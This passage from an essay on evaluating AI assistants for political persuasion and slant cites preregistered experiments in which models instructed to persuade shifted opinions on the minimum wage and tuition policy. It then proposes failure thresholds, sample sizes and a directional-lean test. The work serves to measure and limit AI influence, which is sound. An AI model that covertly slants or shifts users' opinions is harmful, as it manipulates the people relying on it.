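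Experiments of this size are feasible. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in two preregistered experiments with 19,145 people in total. The larger had 12,988 participants, well above the 7,800 in the example. Some people talked with a model instructed to change their view on the minimum wage or on college tuition for illegal immigrants. A comparison group mostly watched an unrelated video.

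In the larger experiment, the models raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. In the other experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted opinions on the minimum wage by 16.7 points and Grok 4 by 10.7, each with a margin of error just under 3 points. Large samples can therefore distinguish between models, at least when the effects are this big.

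But these models argued openly, and Chen and colleagues measured opinions only right after the conversation. Their study shows that a company can recruit enough people to detect a small effect, but it doesn't show that ordinary framing has one. It also shows why developers should test the exact version that users get, since a ranking of models based on one set of instructions may be wrong for a product that uses another. Instructing GPT-5 to persuade with information roughly halved its effect, from 20.4 to 11.0 points, while the same instruction did not weaken Claude.

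### What should count as a failure

No assistant could pass a test that required zero influence. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity don't score zero on its bias scale. If scoring gets strict enough, it penalises harmless differences in wording. Anthropic notes, for example, that models would rarely pass if both answers in a pair had to use a qualifying word such as "although" in the same place.

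Human writing is a more realistic standard. A model could fail if it frames news on a subject more often than people do. Based on Pastorino and Moosavi's figures, that threshold would be 53% for politics and 31% for health and science. Under this standard, any slant already in journalism counts as acceptable. It may also be too lenient for an assistant that reaches far more people than a single journalist does.

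For experiments with people, the developer should decide in advance what size of shift is acceptable. The margin of error should lie entirely inside that range, as it did when Aldahoul and colleagues tested models that behaved naturally. A statistically insignificant result isn't enough, because an experiment with ten people would almost never find a significant effect. If the limit is 0.1 standard deviations and the true effect is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about 1,700 people per group, or about 330 with a baseline measurement that correlates 0.9 with the outcome.

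A limit on the size of the shift would wrongly fail an assistant that changed people's minds by telling them something true and important. One remedy is to add a group that spends an hour reading a thorough file on the housing plan that both supporters and opponents have approved as fair. If the assistant's users end up close to this group, even a large shift is acceptable. If they end up further from it than people who used no AI, even a small shift is a problem. However, the two sides may not agree on a file, and well-informed people may still disagree on moral questions for good reasons.

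The acceptable size of a shift in opinion should also depend on what people do with their opinions, so the limit should be lower for an election than for a local housing plan. For health advice, the limit should apply to the people who ask rather than the whole population. If a slanted answer led 5% more of them to give their children raw milk, the assistant should fail the test.

A developer can also check whether small slants point the same way. Suppose a text test covers 100 political topics and the assistant leans slightly to the left or right on each. If the direction were random, 61 or more topics would lean the same way only about 4% of the time. That result would justify a closer look even if each slant were too small to detect in an experiment with people. It wouldn't prove that the assistant was unfair, because the evidence might favour one side on most of the topics chosen. An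 assistant whose slants cancel out across topics can still mislead someone who asks about only one of them, so a developer needs a limit for each topic as well as for the overall lean.
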